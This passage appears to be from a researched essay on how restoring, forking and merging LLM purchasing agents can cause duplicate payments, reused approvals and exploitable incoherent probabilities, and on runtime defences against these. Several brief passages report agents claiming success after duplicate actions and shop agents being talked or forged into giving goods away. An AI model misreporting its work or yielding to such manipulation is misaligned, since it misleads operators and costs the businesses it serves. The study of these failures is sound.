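Cline lets its user restore the files, the task history, or both. If the user restores only the history, the agent forgets its later work but can still find the files from it. It could then infer what it has forgotten, like the agent that worked out what it must have known from a ticket in its account. If the user restores only the files, the agent keeps all its memories, some of which are now out of date. For example, if the agent repaired a program and ran the tests, and the user then restores the version from before the repair, the agent still remembers that the tests passed. The safety proofs for conditionalization don't cover this agent, because they assume that it cannot be mistaken about its evidence.

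Wu and colleagues ran 347 tasks on each of five systems and restored a randomly chosen checkpoint from each run. They found mismatches between restored parts in 489 of the 694 runs with Hermes and Cline, and none with LangGraph, CrewAI or E2B. They also repeated the steps after each checkpoint, and in 1,174 of all 1,735 runs the agent did something different that mattered to the task. A supplier who makes the same offer to a restored agent fifty times may therefore get several different answers.

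### Agents that do and do not know about a restore

*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that comes closest to the resets in the Sleeping Beauty problem. It was built for agents that search for a solution by trying an action, backing up and trying another. A restore brings back files and memory together, and the agent's process continues from the instruction after the checkpoint, "entirely unaware of the rollback". A restore takes 1.86 milliseconds on average, so fifty take less than a tenth of a second, not counting the time the model needs to answer. The same mechanism can start up to 64 copies from one saved state.

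The restored process does not remember its earlier runs, although it might notice a gap if it read the clock. A controller outside the sandbox keeps a tree of all the saved states, so the operator knows what the agent has forgotten. A bookie could use that knowledge to exploit the agent, but the operator uses it to choose the best branch.

A DeltaBox restore resets an agent's beliefs only if the agent keeps them in the sandbox, whose files and processes DeltaBox manages. When Dong and colleagues connected DeltaBox to LangGraph, LangGraph kept its own state on the host machine, so restoring the sandbox alone would not change the agent's conversation.

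*PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that returns files, processes and some remote data to an earlier state but doesn't rewind the agent's conversation. The system adds a note that a rollback has taken place, with the contents of the restored state and the outcomes of earlier attempts from it. Formally this isn't a reset, because the agent keeps its evidence. It can conditionalize on each failed attempt, and the dispute between halfers and thirders doesn't arise. In a Mario platform game, an agent that could retry from saved states scored fifteen times as much as one that couldn't, though this comparison doesn't separate the benefit of remembering from the benefit of trying again.

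Wang and Zheng's Linux mechanism, branch contexts, can keep either the first branch that succeeds or the highest-scoring branch once all have finished. Neither method pools the copies' credences, so both avoid the errors of averaging and double counting. But selection can lose evidence that only a discarded copy had, such as that a caterer was about to go bankrupt. A third option runs the attempts one after another and passes on feedback from each failure, which preserves some of what the failed copies learned.

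| Operation | What goes back | What the agent remembers | Formal case |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph or CrewAI restore | Conversation and task progress | Nothing after the checkpoint | Reset, with files left behind as possible records |
| Cline restore, files only | Project files | Everything | No reset, but some memories are out of date |
| DeltaBox restore | Files and process memory | Nothing after the checkpoint, if its memory is in the sandbox | Reset that can hide how often the agent has run |
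| Planarian rollback | Files, processes and reversible remote changes | Everything, plus a note about the rollback | No reset |
| Branch contexts | Nothing, since each branch works on its own copy | What happened before the fork and in its own branch | Fork, then selection of one copy |

### A loss that needs no bookie

Suppose the purchasing agent pays a tent supplier a $300 deposit, and its program crashes before saving a new checkpoint. The operator restores the last checkpoint, in which the deposit is still on the agent's to-do list, and the agent pays again. The company has now paid $600 instead of $300, because restoring the checkpoint reset the agent's state without reversing the first payment. This loss can occur even if nobody offers the agent a bet and its credences about the weather and the supplier are perfect.

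Changing the order of the steps doesn't help. If the agent records the deposit as paid before paying it, a crash between the two steps leaves the supplier unpaid. Wu and colleagues tested both orders on 96 workflows, with a failure between the action and the save. 90 workflows went wrong when the agent acted first, and 93 when it saved first. In their main study, only 40 of the 1,735 runs left an outside effect that the restored agent no longer had on record, but few of those tasks involved outside services, which a purchasing agent uses constantly.

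Banks often catch duplicate payments by their reference numbers. This works for ordinary programs, which resend the same request, but a restored agent may write a new request with a different number. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a restored agent with a simulated bank that checked reference numbers. All ten restores led to a duplicate transaction, compared with none in ten runs without a restore. They also found reports of problems with repeated actions in all twelve agent frameworks they surveyed.

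Restoring an agent can also bring back a single-use approval that it has already used. In the *ACRFence* experiments, both attempts to reuse such an approval succeeded when the simulated service checked only that the approval was genuine. When the service kept its own list of used approvals, it rejected every attempt.

Forking can let one approval trigger the same action several times, even without a restore. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested what happens when several processes resume a workflow paused for one human approval. In 36 of 40 test conditions, every process carried out the approved action. In the paper's fix, a process must claim the approval in shared storage before acting, so only one can proceed. The paper also compared five frameworks and found that no two followed the same rules about what a resumed run may repeat. Contrary to its documentation, CrewAI repeated finished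 work instead of skipping it.

An agent can make the same payment twice even when its memory is intact. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran nine models through simulated tasks in which some requests timed out or failed. When an action had gone through and only the confirmation was lost, the strongest models checked the records before trying again and repeated the action in 0.5 percent of cases. When the request was still on its way, the check found nothing, and the same models repeated the action in 56 percent of cases.

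Li proves that checking cannot solve this problem unless there is a known limit on how late a request can arrive. To complete the task, an agent must eventually resend a lost request. But the agent cannot tell a delayed request from a lost one until the delayed request arrives, so it will sometimes resend a request that is only late.

A service can prevent duplicates by accepting an idempotency key, a reference that it will act on only once. When every service accepted such keys, the rate of duplicates fell from 28 to 4 percent. In all the remaining cases, the agent had sent its first request without a key or had changed the key when it retried. A restored agent is also likely to change the key, unless the operator stores it outside the checkpoint or derives it from the order. The operator can't rely on the agent to report the mistake, because the agent reported success in 90 percent of the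 episodes with a duplicate.

### One laptop, two suppliers

A key prevents the same order from going through twice, but it doesn't detect a conflict between two different orders. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must buy one laptop for a school. The agent reserves the budget and saves a checkpoint. The school then approves one purchase, and the agent authorizes payment to supplier R. It then restores the checkpoint to compare supplier L, and asks to merge the L branch into its current work.

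The restored agent remembers neither the approval nor the payment. It may ask the school to approve the purchase again, or it may pay L as well. The payments to L and R are for different orders and have different keys, so neither supplier will see a duplicate.

The solution puts a trusted program, the runtime, between the agent and its tools. The runtime keeps a record that the agent can't change and a restore doesn't erase. The school's policy allows one approval, then payment to one supplier, then shipment.

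| Event | Authorizations on record | What the runtime does |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reserves the budget and saves a checkpoint | reserve | Records both |
| The school approves one purchase | reserve, approve | Adds the approval |
| The agent pays R | reserve, approve, pay R | Adds the payment |
| The agent restores the checkpoint | reserve, approve, pay R | Leaves the record of authorizations unchanged |
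| The restored agent asks for approval | reserve, approve, pay R | Reuses the existing approval |
| The agent tries to pay L | reserve, approve, pay R | Refuses, because the policy forbids paying both |

Merging the branches doesn't get around the policy. The agent can select one of two alternative branches only if the other has made no recorded progress, and the payment to R counts as progress. A merge that keeps both branches would require both payments.

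The agent should have forked earlier, after the approval and before any payment. It could still have finished the purchase with either supplier then, so the runtime would have accepted a fork into two alternatives. The first payment would have selected the supplier and blocked the other branch.

### How the checker decides

Before allowing a fork, restore or merge, the runtime has to know whether the edited task can still finish without breaking the policy. Zheng and colleagues' checker starts by listing every order of actions that would achieve this. It then removes any order that could at some point leave no permitted way to complete a required result. Each removal may make another order unsafe, so the checker repeats this step until there is nothing more to remove. If no orders remain, it rejects the edit and returns a proof that the edit cannot be carried out safely. Otherwise, the remaining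 orders are the largest set that the runtime can safely allow.

Repeating the process matters because two plans that are each safe alone can be unsafe together. Suppose a company needs two ways to release software. In a normal release, it gets approval and then deploys. In an emergency, it deploys and then files a report. Its policy permits both sequences but forbids deploying first and getting approval afterwards.

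If the company deploys first, it can no longer complete a normal release, so the checker removes the emergency sequence. The company then can't complete the emergency release even from the start, so the checker removes the normal sequence too. No orders remain, so the checker rejects the combined plan.

An edit can also be unsafe because it removes too much. Only the school can give up the option of buying from either supplier, so if it still wants that option, the agent must not delete R from the plan, even if every remaining step obeys the policy.

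### Why a log of authorizations is not enough

Zheng and colleagues prove that a checker that always gives the right answer needs four kinds of record:

- the structure of the task and the results it still requires
- which calls refer to the same action
- earlier authorizations and how far each call has progressed
- which version of the rules applies to a call that overlaps with an edit

For each kind of record, the paper constructs two situations that look identical without that record but require opposite answers. Suppose the log shows that the school has approved one laptop purchase, and a restored branch contains a request for approval. The runtime should reuse the approval if the request is for the same laptop, but refuse if it is for a second one. The log and the wording of the request can be the same in both cases, so the runtime also needs a record of which purchase the approval and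 the request each belong to.

The paper uses Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove that the checker accepts an edit exactly when a safe set of orders exists. The Lean proofs cover two forms each of fork, restore and merge, as well as the switch from old rules to new ones while calls are under way. They also show that the guarantee still holds after any finite sequence of later calls and edits. The paper proves by hand, rather than in Lean, that all four kinds of record are necessary and that the runtime behaves like an ideal one that makes every change in a single step.

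In tests with 2 to 128 possible results, the checker took at most 54 milliseconds to accept an edit. It can become slow when many actions may happen in any order. Six such actions have 720 possible orders, which took about 50 milliseconds to list, but ten have more than 3.6 million. The guarantees also require every tool call to go through the runtime, so they would not cover a purchase made through another channel.

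### Replaying, delaying and reversing actions

Other defences need less detailed records. *ACRFence* proposes a design that logs every irreversible action and, after a restore, uses a small language model to compare each new request with the log. If the request means the same thing as a logged one, the agent receives the old response and the action isn't repeated. If it differs, the system blocks the request, shows the agent the log and requires an explicit fork. The paper measured the failures described above but didn't implement or test this defence, and the small model could make mistakes when comparing requests.

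Atomix (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) holds back irreversible actions until the operator's software confirms that the work they belong to should go ahead. In a test where it was given correct labels for which actions are irreversible, it released all 500 valid emails and none of the 500 invalid ones. It can also stop a losing branch from sending an email that only the winning branch should send.

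The evidence for Atomix's handling of failures is more mixed. On simulated customer-service tasks with many failing tool calls, it completed 57 percent cleanly, while six other methods completed at most 7 percent. But a simpler method that restored checkpoints and replayed the work completed 53 percent, one task fewer out of 30.

Planarian reverses remote changes where it can. Its prototype saves the old contents of a database before changing it, so that a rollback can restore them, and refuses requests it cannot make reversible. Applied to purchases, this refusal rule would stop an agent from paying any non-refundable deposit. Planarian also doesn't let a forked copy use a remote service that can undo changes but can't keep separate branches. *DART* (2026) limits where an agent may roll back to, since a technically possible restore can still conflict with what later steps have committed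 to.

### Losses that pass every check

These defences can stop an agent from repeating an action or combining actions that a policy forbids. They don't check whether its credences and prices make sense. In the street-closure case, the restored agent sold a ticket for 50 cents after buying it for 99. The sale doesn't repeat the purchase, and most policies would allow both, so the exact checker would accept the restore.

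The *ACRFence* design might prevent this loss if it treated the sale as a new kind of request and showed the agent its log, including the price it had paid.

An authorization log also does not protect against a supplier who repeats an offer until the agent accepts. When the agent refuses an overpriced tent contract, the log doesn't record the refusal, because nothing was authorized. After a restore, neither the agent nor the runtime has a record of it. Planarian's agent would still have one, because a rollback leaves its conversation unchanged, but a new agent started for a new conversation would not. The operator therefore still needs the ledger of offers and answers.

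The exact checker can ensure that two branches don't both pay for a laptop, but it doesn't specify how to combine their credences in rain when they merge. If the operator averages the credences, the merged agent is still vulnerable to Lewis's three bets, even if every purchase is properly authorized.

Separate copies of an agent can also lose money through purchases that are each valid. For example, one copy might buy a ticket that pays if it rains while another buys one that pays if it doesn't, at 59 cents each. Neither order duplicates the other, and discarding one copy afterwards doesn't undo its purchase.

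An operator could use Atomix to catch this loss, because it allows a custom check to run before a group of held actions becomes final. If both purchases were in the same group, the check could add up their prices and detect that the company was about to pay $1.18 for a guaranteed $1. The operator would have to write that check, and the sellers would have to keep their offers open until it had run.

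## How language models fare when their beliefs and choices are tested

A purchasing agent built on a language model bases its prices on the model's probability estimates, and researchers can check whether trading on those estimates would guarantee a loss. They usually ask for each estimate in a separate conversation. Every conversation starts from the same parameters and contains none of the other answers, so the conversations are much like forked copies that cannot communicate.

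### Prices quoted in separate conversations

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned the sure loss into a score. They asked models logically related questions one at a time, treated the answers as prices, and calculated the profit that a trader could guarantee. In their scheme, prices move against the trader as it buys. If a model gives an event probability *p* and its opposite probability *q*, the guaranteed profit is

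−2 log(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)).

This is zero when *p* and *q* add up to 1, and about 0.01 when they are 0.5 and 0.6. Paleka and colleagues counted 0.01 or more as a failure. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of its time, failed 58 percent of these checks on questions from forecasting sites and 52 percent on questions from news articles. It failed about as often when the second question reworded the first.

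Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested fifteen newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They showed each model a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked, in separate sessions, for the probabilities of 14 related claims about the next day's return. One model gave 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise and 0.8167 to a small move in either direction. Suppose a ticket on each claim pays $1 if the claim is true. A bookie can buy tickets on the first two from the model for 78.33 cents and sell it a ticket on the third for 81.67 cents. The payouts cancel whatever the return, so the model loses 3.3 cents on the three tickets, or 1.1 cents per ticket.

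The average loss per dollar ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' accuracy varied far less. GPT-OSS-120B gave identical answers 95 percent of the time when asked the same question five times, so randomness explains little of its incoherence. When given all 14 claims in one query, it lost almost nothing.

Irrelevant remarks increased the losses, in some cases about tenfold. The remarks included "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" and a gut feeling that the probability was around 70 percent. A supplier who can add such a remark to one copy's conversation but not another's may therefore be able to make the copies' prices diverge.

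Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, split sets of mutually exclusive outcomes among several models, so each model estimated probabilities without seeing how they had to fit with the others' estimates. In one example, four models each estimated the chance that a different sector would produce the year's largest IPO by a US AI startup. Their estimates added up to 2.50. A company that used those estimates as prices and bought a ticket paying $1 on every outcome would pay $2.50 to collect $1.

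Most of these trials mixed different models, but one used four fresh runs of Claude Haiku 4.5. Between 22 and 60 percent of the incoherence remained, depending on question type. Turning off random sampling didn't remove the incoherence. A panel of stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, reduced the average error on sets of mutually exclusive outcomes by 39 percent, but nearly 98 percent of the combined forecasts were still incoherent.

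A program can repair such a set of prices with simple arithmetic. In the example, it would subtract about 0.375 from each of the four answers to bring the total down to 1, but someone has to tell it that exactly one of the outcomes will happen. When Kotawala instead told the models this and showed them one another's answers, the average error fell by less than half.

Prices repaired to be consistent may still be poor forecasts. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model to revise the answers of a GPT-5.1 forecaster that could search the news. The smaller model read the forecaster's answers to a group of related questions, along with the reasoning behind each. Its revisions cut the measures of inconsistency by 82 to 90 percent and improved the Brier score by 9.3 percent. Moving the answers to the nearest consistent set removed all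 the inconsistency but improved the score by only 2.8 percent. Without the written reasoning, the trained model improved the score by only 2.7 percent. Likewise, forked copies that merge get a better result by sharing their evidence than by combining their conclusions.

### Do models update like conditionalizers?

Suppose an agent has seen 50 deliveries from a supplier and gives the next one a 0.2 chance of being late. It then invents the next 20 deliveries, drawing them from its own predictions, and forecasts again. Over many repetitions, its new forecasts should still average 0.2, because invented deliveries contain no evidence. This is the averaging requirement behind Reflection, and statisticians call it the martingale property.

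Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on simple artificial data for the martingale property, which requires that a model's forecasts not drift on average as it extends the data with its own samples. The forecasts could pass when the models generated short sequences, but they drifted over longer ones. Falck and colleagues concluded that the models were not learning from examples in a Bayesian way.

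Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, found that when the small model Llama-3.1-8B answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one conversation, its probabilities instead drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Putting five independently generated answers in the prompt reduced the early drift. A reset would undo the settling, because it returns the agent to the start of the conversation, where its probabilities are least stable.

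Newer models do much better when they can reason before answering. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented classes of proteins and gave models the starting probabilities and the results of successive experiments. Without reasoning, the models broke Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models calculated the exact probabilities and stayed consistent over more than ten results. Using code, they closely approximated answers that had no exact formula.

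In these protein tests, the experimenters supplied the starting probabilities and the rules linking results to classes, but a purchasing agent has to estimate for itself how often a council sends a mistaken notice. Lewis's bookie profits when the agent's new price differs from its earlier conditional credence, even if both are reasonable estimates.

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compares models' final probabilities with those implied by their own earlier answers. In one experiment, the two matched well for both GPT-4o and Claude. In another, 99 percent of GPT-4o's answers implied that the evidence was impossible under one of the two hypotheses. By Bayes' rule, the other hypothesis would then be certain, yet about a quarter of GPT-4o's final probabilities were below 95 percent.

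A model's stated probabilities may also differ from how it trades. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) therefore tests separately whether a model's stated beliefs are coherent and whether they match its actions. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) decodes beliefs from inside fine-tuned models and finds that they do not depend on the order of the evidence. But in one of its analyses, errors in the decoded beliefs did not significantly predict errors in the models' choices. An operator testing whether an agent is exploitable should offer it trades as well as ask it for probabilities.

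### Choices involving copies and predictors

In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and others published a set of questions about Newcomb's problem and similar cases. Some questions have uncontroversial answers, such as those about what causal decision theory recommends. Others ask for the model's own view on a choice that divides decision theorists, and models from different companies gave considerably different answers to these. Models that did better on the uncontroversial questions tended to favour evidential decision theory, and a model's leaning was fairly consistent across types of question.

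Leaning towards evidential decision theory would help an agent refuse the seller who predicts which box it will buy, but could let it be exploited in Conitzer's coloured-rooms problem. The questions measure what models say about such problems, and a model may behave differently when one looks like an ordinary purchase.

In *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, Casper (2020) argues that even a highly capable system could keep a weakness of this kind if its ordinary work never exposed it. Casper supports this with thought experiments, one of which produces a sure loss without a predictor or a second copy of the agent. In it, an agent can take a gamble that loses $1 if the agent has a certain hidden condition and wins $1 if it doesn't. More than 75 percent of agents that take the gamble have the condition, and more than 75 percent of those that decline don't.

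A causal agent that at first thinks it probably lacks the condition takes the gamble, since doing so can't give it the condition. That choice is then evidence that it has the condition, so it accepts a second bet, which wins 50 cents if it has the condition and loses $1.50 if it doesn't.

| | Has the condition | Lacks the condition |
|---|---|---|
| The gamble | −$1.00 | +$1.00 |
| The later bet | +$0.50 | −$1.50 |
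| Total | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |

An experimenter could try this on a language model by using which of two versions is running as the hidden condition, provided the two versions tend to choose differently.

### Does next-word prediction guarantee a loss?

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next words of a text and then chooses among them. Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that any system built this way is open to sure losses. Suppose the agent's awnings might arrive on Thursday, on Friday or later, and the model is considering three views about the chances. It gives the first view a 0.4 probability of being right, and the other two 0.3 each.

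| | First view (0.4) | Second view (0.3) | Third view (0.3) | Most probable answer | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday | 30% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 21% |
| Friday | 40% | 20% | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| Thursday or Friday | 70% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 46% |

A model that always gives its most probable answer gives 30 percent for Thursday, 40 percent for Friday, and 30 percent for either day. If each ticket pays $100 when correct, the model will buy the first two for $30 and $40 and sell the third for $30. The payouts cancel, so it loses $40 no matter when the awnings arrive. A person with the same uncertainty could avoid this loss by using the averages in the last column, which obey the laws of probability. If the model instead picks answers at random in proportion to their probability, it can give conflicting answers even to a single question.

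Goldstein gives a similar argument about preferences. A model split between several rankings of three options can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability 0.6. It will then pay a small price for each of three swaps and end up with the option it had at the start.

The argument requires the model to answer in separate conversations. It also assumes that the model's word probabilities are consistent with the meaning of the questions and spread over several answers. Goldstein thinks training will keep them spread out, because a model that predicts human text does badly if it puts all its probability on one estimate.

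Training on outcomes weakens that last assumption. If trainers score the model's stated probability by its Brier score, the best answer for Thursday is the average, 21 percent. This rewards the model for putting nearly all its word probability on "21". Goldstein considers later fine-tuning irrelevant, because a fine-tuned model still chooses words by their probabilities. But this leads to the $40 loss only if the probabilities are spread over conflicting answers. GPT-OSS-120B's answers hardly varied between runs in Andrews and Sarkar's tests, which suggests that its probabilities were not spread this way. It still lost 0.2 cents per dollar, so its answers to different questions were inconsistent with each other even though its answer to each question was stable.

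Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, finds that next-word training can expose a model to a sure loss regardless of how it picks its answer. Suppose half the training text comes from an author who asserts a claim and half from one who denies it, each with a recognizable style. A perfect predictor of that text might give the claim probability 0.6 when asked in the first style and 0.4 when asked in the second. A bookie can then use the first style to sell the model a ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if the claim is true, and use the second to buy it back for 40 cents. The model's probability changes because style is good evidence about which author is writing, even though a customer's choice of wording is no evidence about the claim.

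A different training goal can close this gap, though more data would not. Dragonevskiy trained small models against an adversary that searched for profitable bets, which cut the models' losses from bets on a claim and its negation to about a hundredth. Half the runs ended in uninformative answers until Dragonevskiy also rewarded accuracy. The largest models, with 7 billion parameters, became coherent partly by becoming almost certain of most answers. Such a model may be safe from the tested bets and still lose heavily on bets where its near-certain answer is wrong.

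Memory and tools weaken the assumption that conversations are separate. Goldstein accepts that a model could be coherent within one conversation, where it can see its earlier answers, and suggests that the agent might be the conversation rather than the underlying model. GPT-OSS-120B's near-zero loss when it saw all 14 claims together supports this. In one of Kotawala's tests, a strong reasoning model that could consult the other models through tools produced no incoherent forecasts in 200 trials, but it needed many extra calls.

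Goldstein's argument applies best to agents whose operators fork or reset them without giving the copies a shared record, because each copy then answers in its own conversation. It therefore doesn't show that every agent built on a language model must lose.

### Money that agents have actually lost

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, let an agent built on Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. During the experiment, called Project Vend, the business's value fell from roughly $1,000 to less than $800 in about a month. The sharpest fall came when the agent stocked up on metal cubes and, without proper research, priced them below cost. This loss came from bad judgement, not from forgetting or from inconsistent copies.

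Employees also used ordinary persuasion to get discount codes and free goods from the agent. When someone pointed out that nearly all its customers were employees who qualified for the staff discount, it announced it would end the codes, but within days it was offering them again. The agent relied on notes because its full history was too long for the model to read at once, so it may have forgotten its decision. It may also have remembered and given in again, and Anthropic's published account doesn't show which happened.

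Later that year, *The Wall Street Journal* hosted a similar shop in its newsroom. Reporters persuaded the agent running it to cut its prices to zero. After the organizers added a second agent to supervise the first, the reporters used forged company documents to get free goods again. The shop ended up more than $1,000 in the red. The losses came mainly from persuasion and deception, and the second agent offered little protection because it also accepted the forged documents.

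None of the experiments described here forked or reset a working agent and then offered it Lewis's, Hitchcock's or Conitzer's bets. Kotawala's four fresh runs of one model come closest, but they involved no earlier purchases that the model could forget and no uncertainty about how many times it had run. An operator therefore can't use these results to estimate how often a current agent would accept such a series of bets.

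### What keeps the losses small

An agent can protect itself from small inconsistencies by demanding a margin on every trade, because a loss stays certain only if it is larger than the margins combined. Transaction fees reduce the bookie's profit in the same way. A margin of a quarter of a cent per dollar of tickets would cancel GPT-OSS-120B's average loss in Andrews and Sarkar's tests, but not its loss on its worst days. Mistral Small 3.2 would need a margin of about 20 cents, which would make it refuse most good deals as well. The agent in Goldstein's example loses $40 on three $100 tickets, so it would need a margin of more than 13 cents per dollar.

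A spending cap limits the damage whatever its cause, but it has to apply to the account that all the copies share. If each of 20 copies may spend $50, together they can still empty a $1,000 budget. The total spent also has to carry over when the agent is reset, or each reset will give it a new allowance.

A shared ledger can prevent the loss altogether if a program checks each new trade against every copy's trades and reserves it before another copy can make a conflicting one. Goldstein suggests that people could use money pumps to take resources from a rogue AI system, but this would be much harder if the system had such a ledger.

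Few suppliers can act as the bookie. A tent company, for example, doesn't sell bets on every possible weather report, and it may deal with only one copy of the agent. Andrews and Sarkar stress that nobody could trade on the forecasts they studied, so their "profits" measure incoherence rather than income. An agent that answers the public is more exposed, because one customer can open many conversations and compare the quotes.

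A bookie would have to trade about $97,000 of tickets to take $200 from GPT-OSS-120B at its average rate of loss, and about $1,000 of tickets to take the same amount from Mistral Small 3.2. Project Vend lost roughly $200 without any such bets, through bad prices and discounts for customers who asked.
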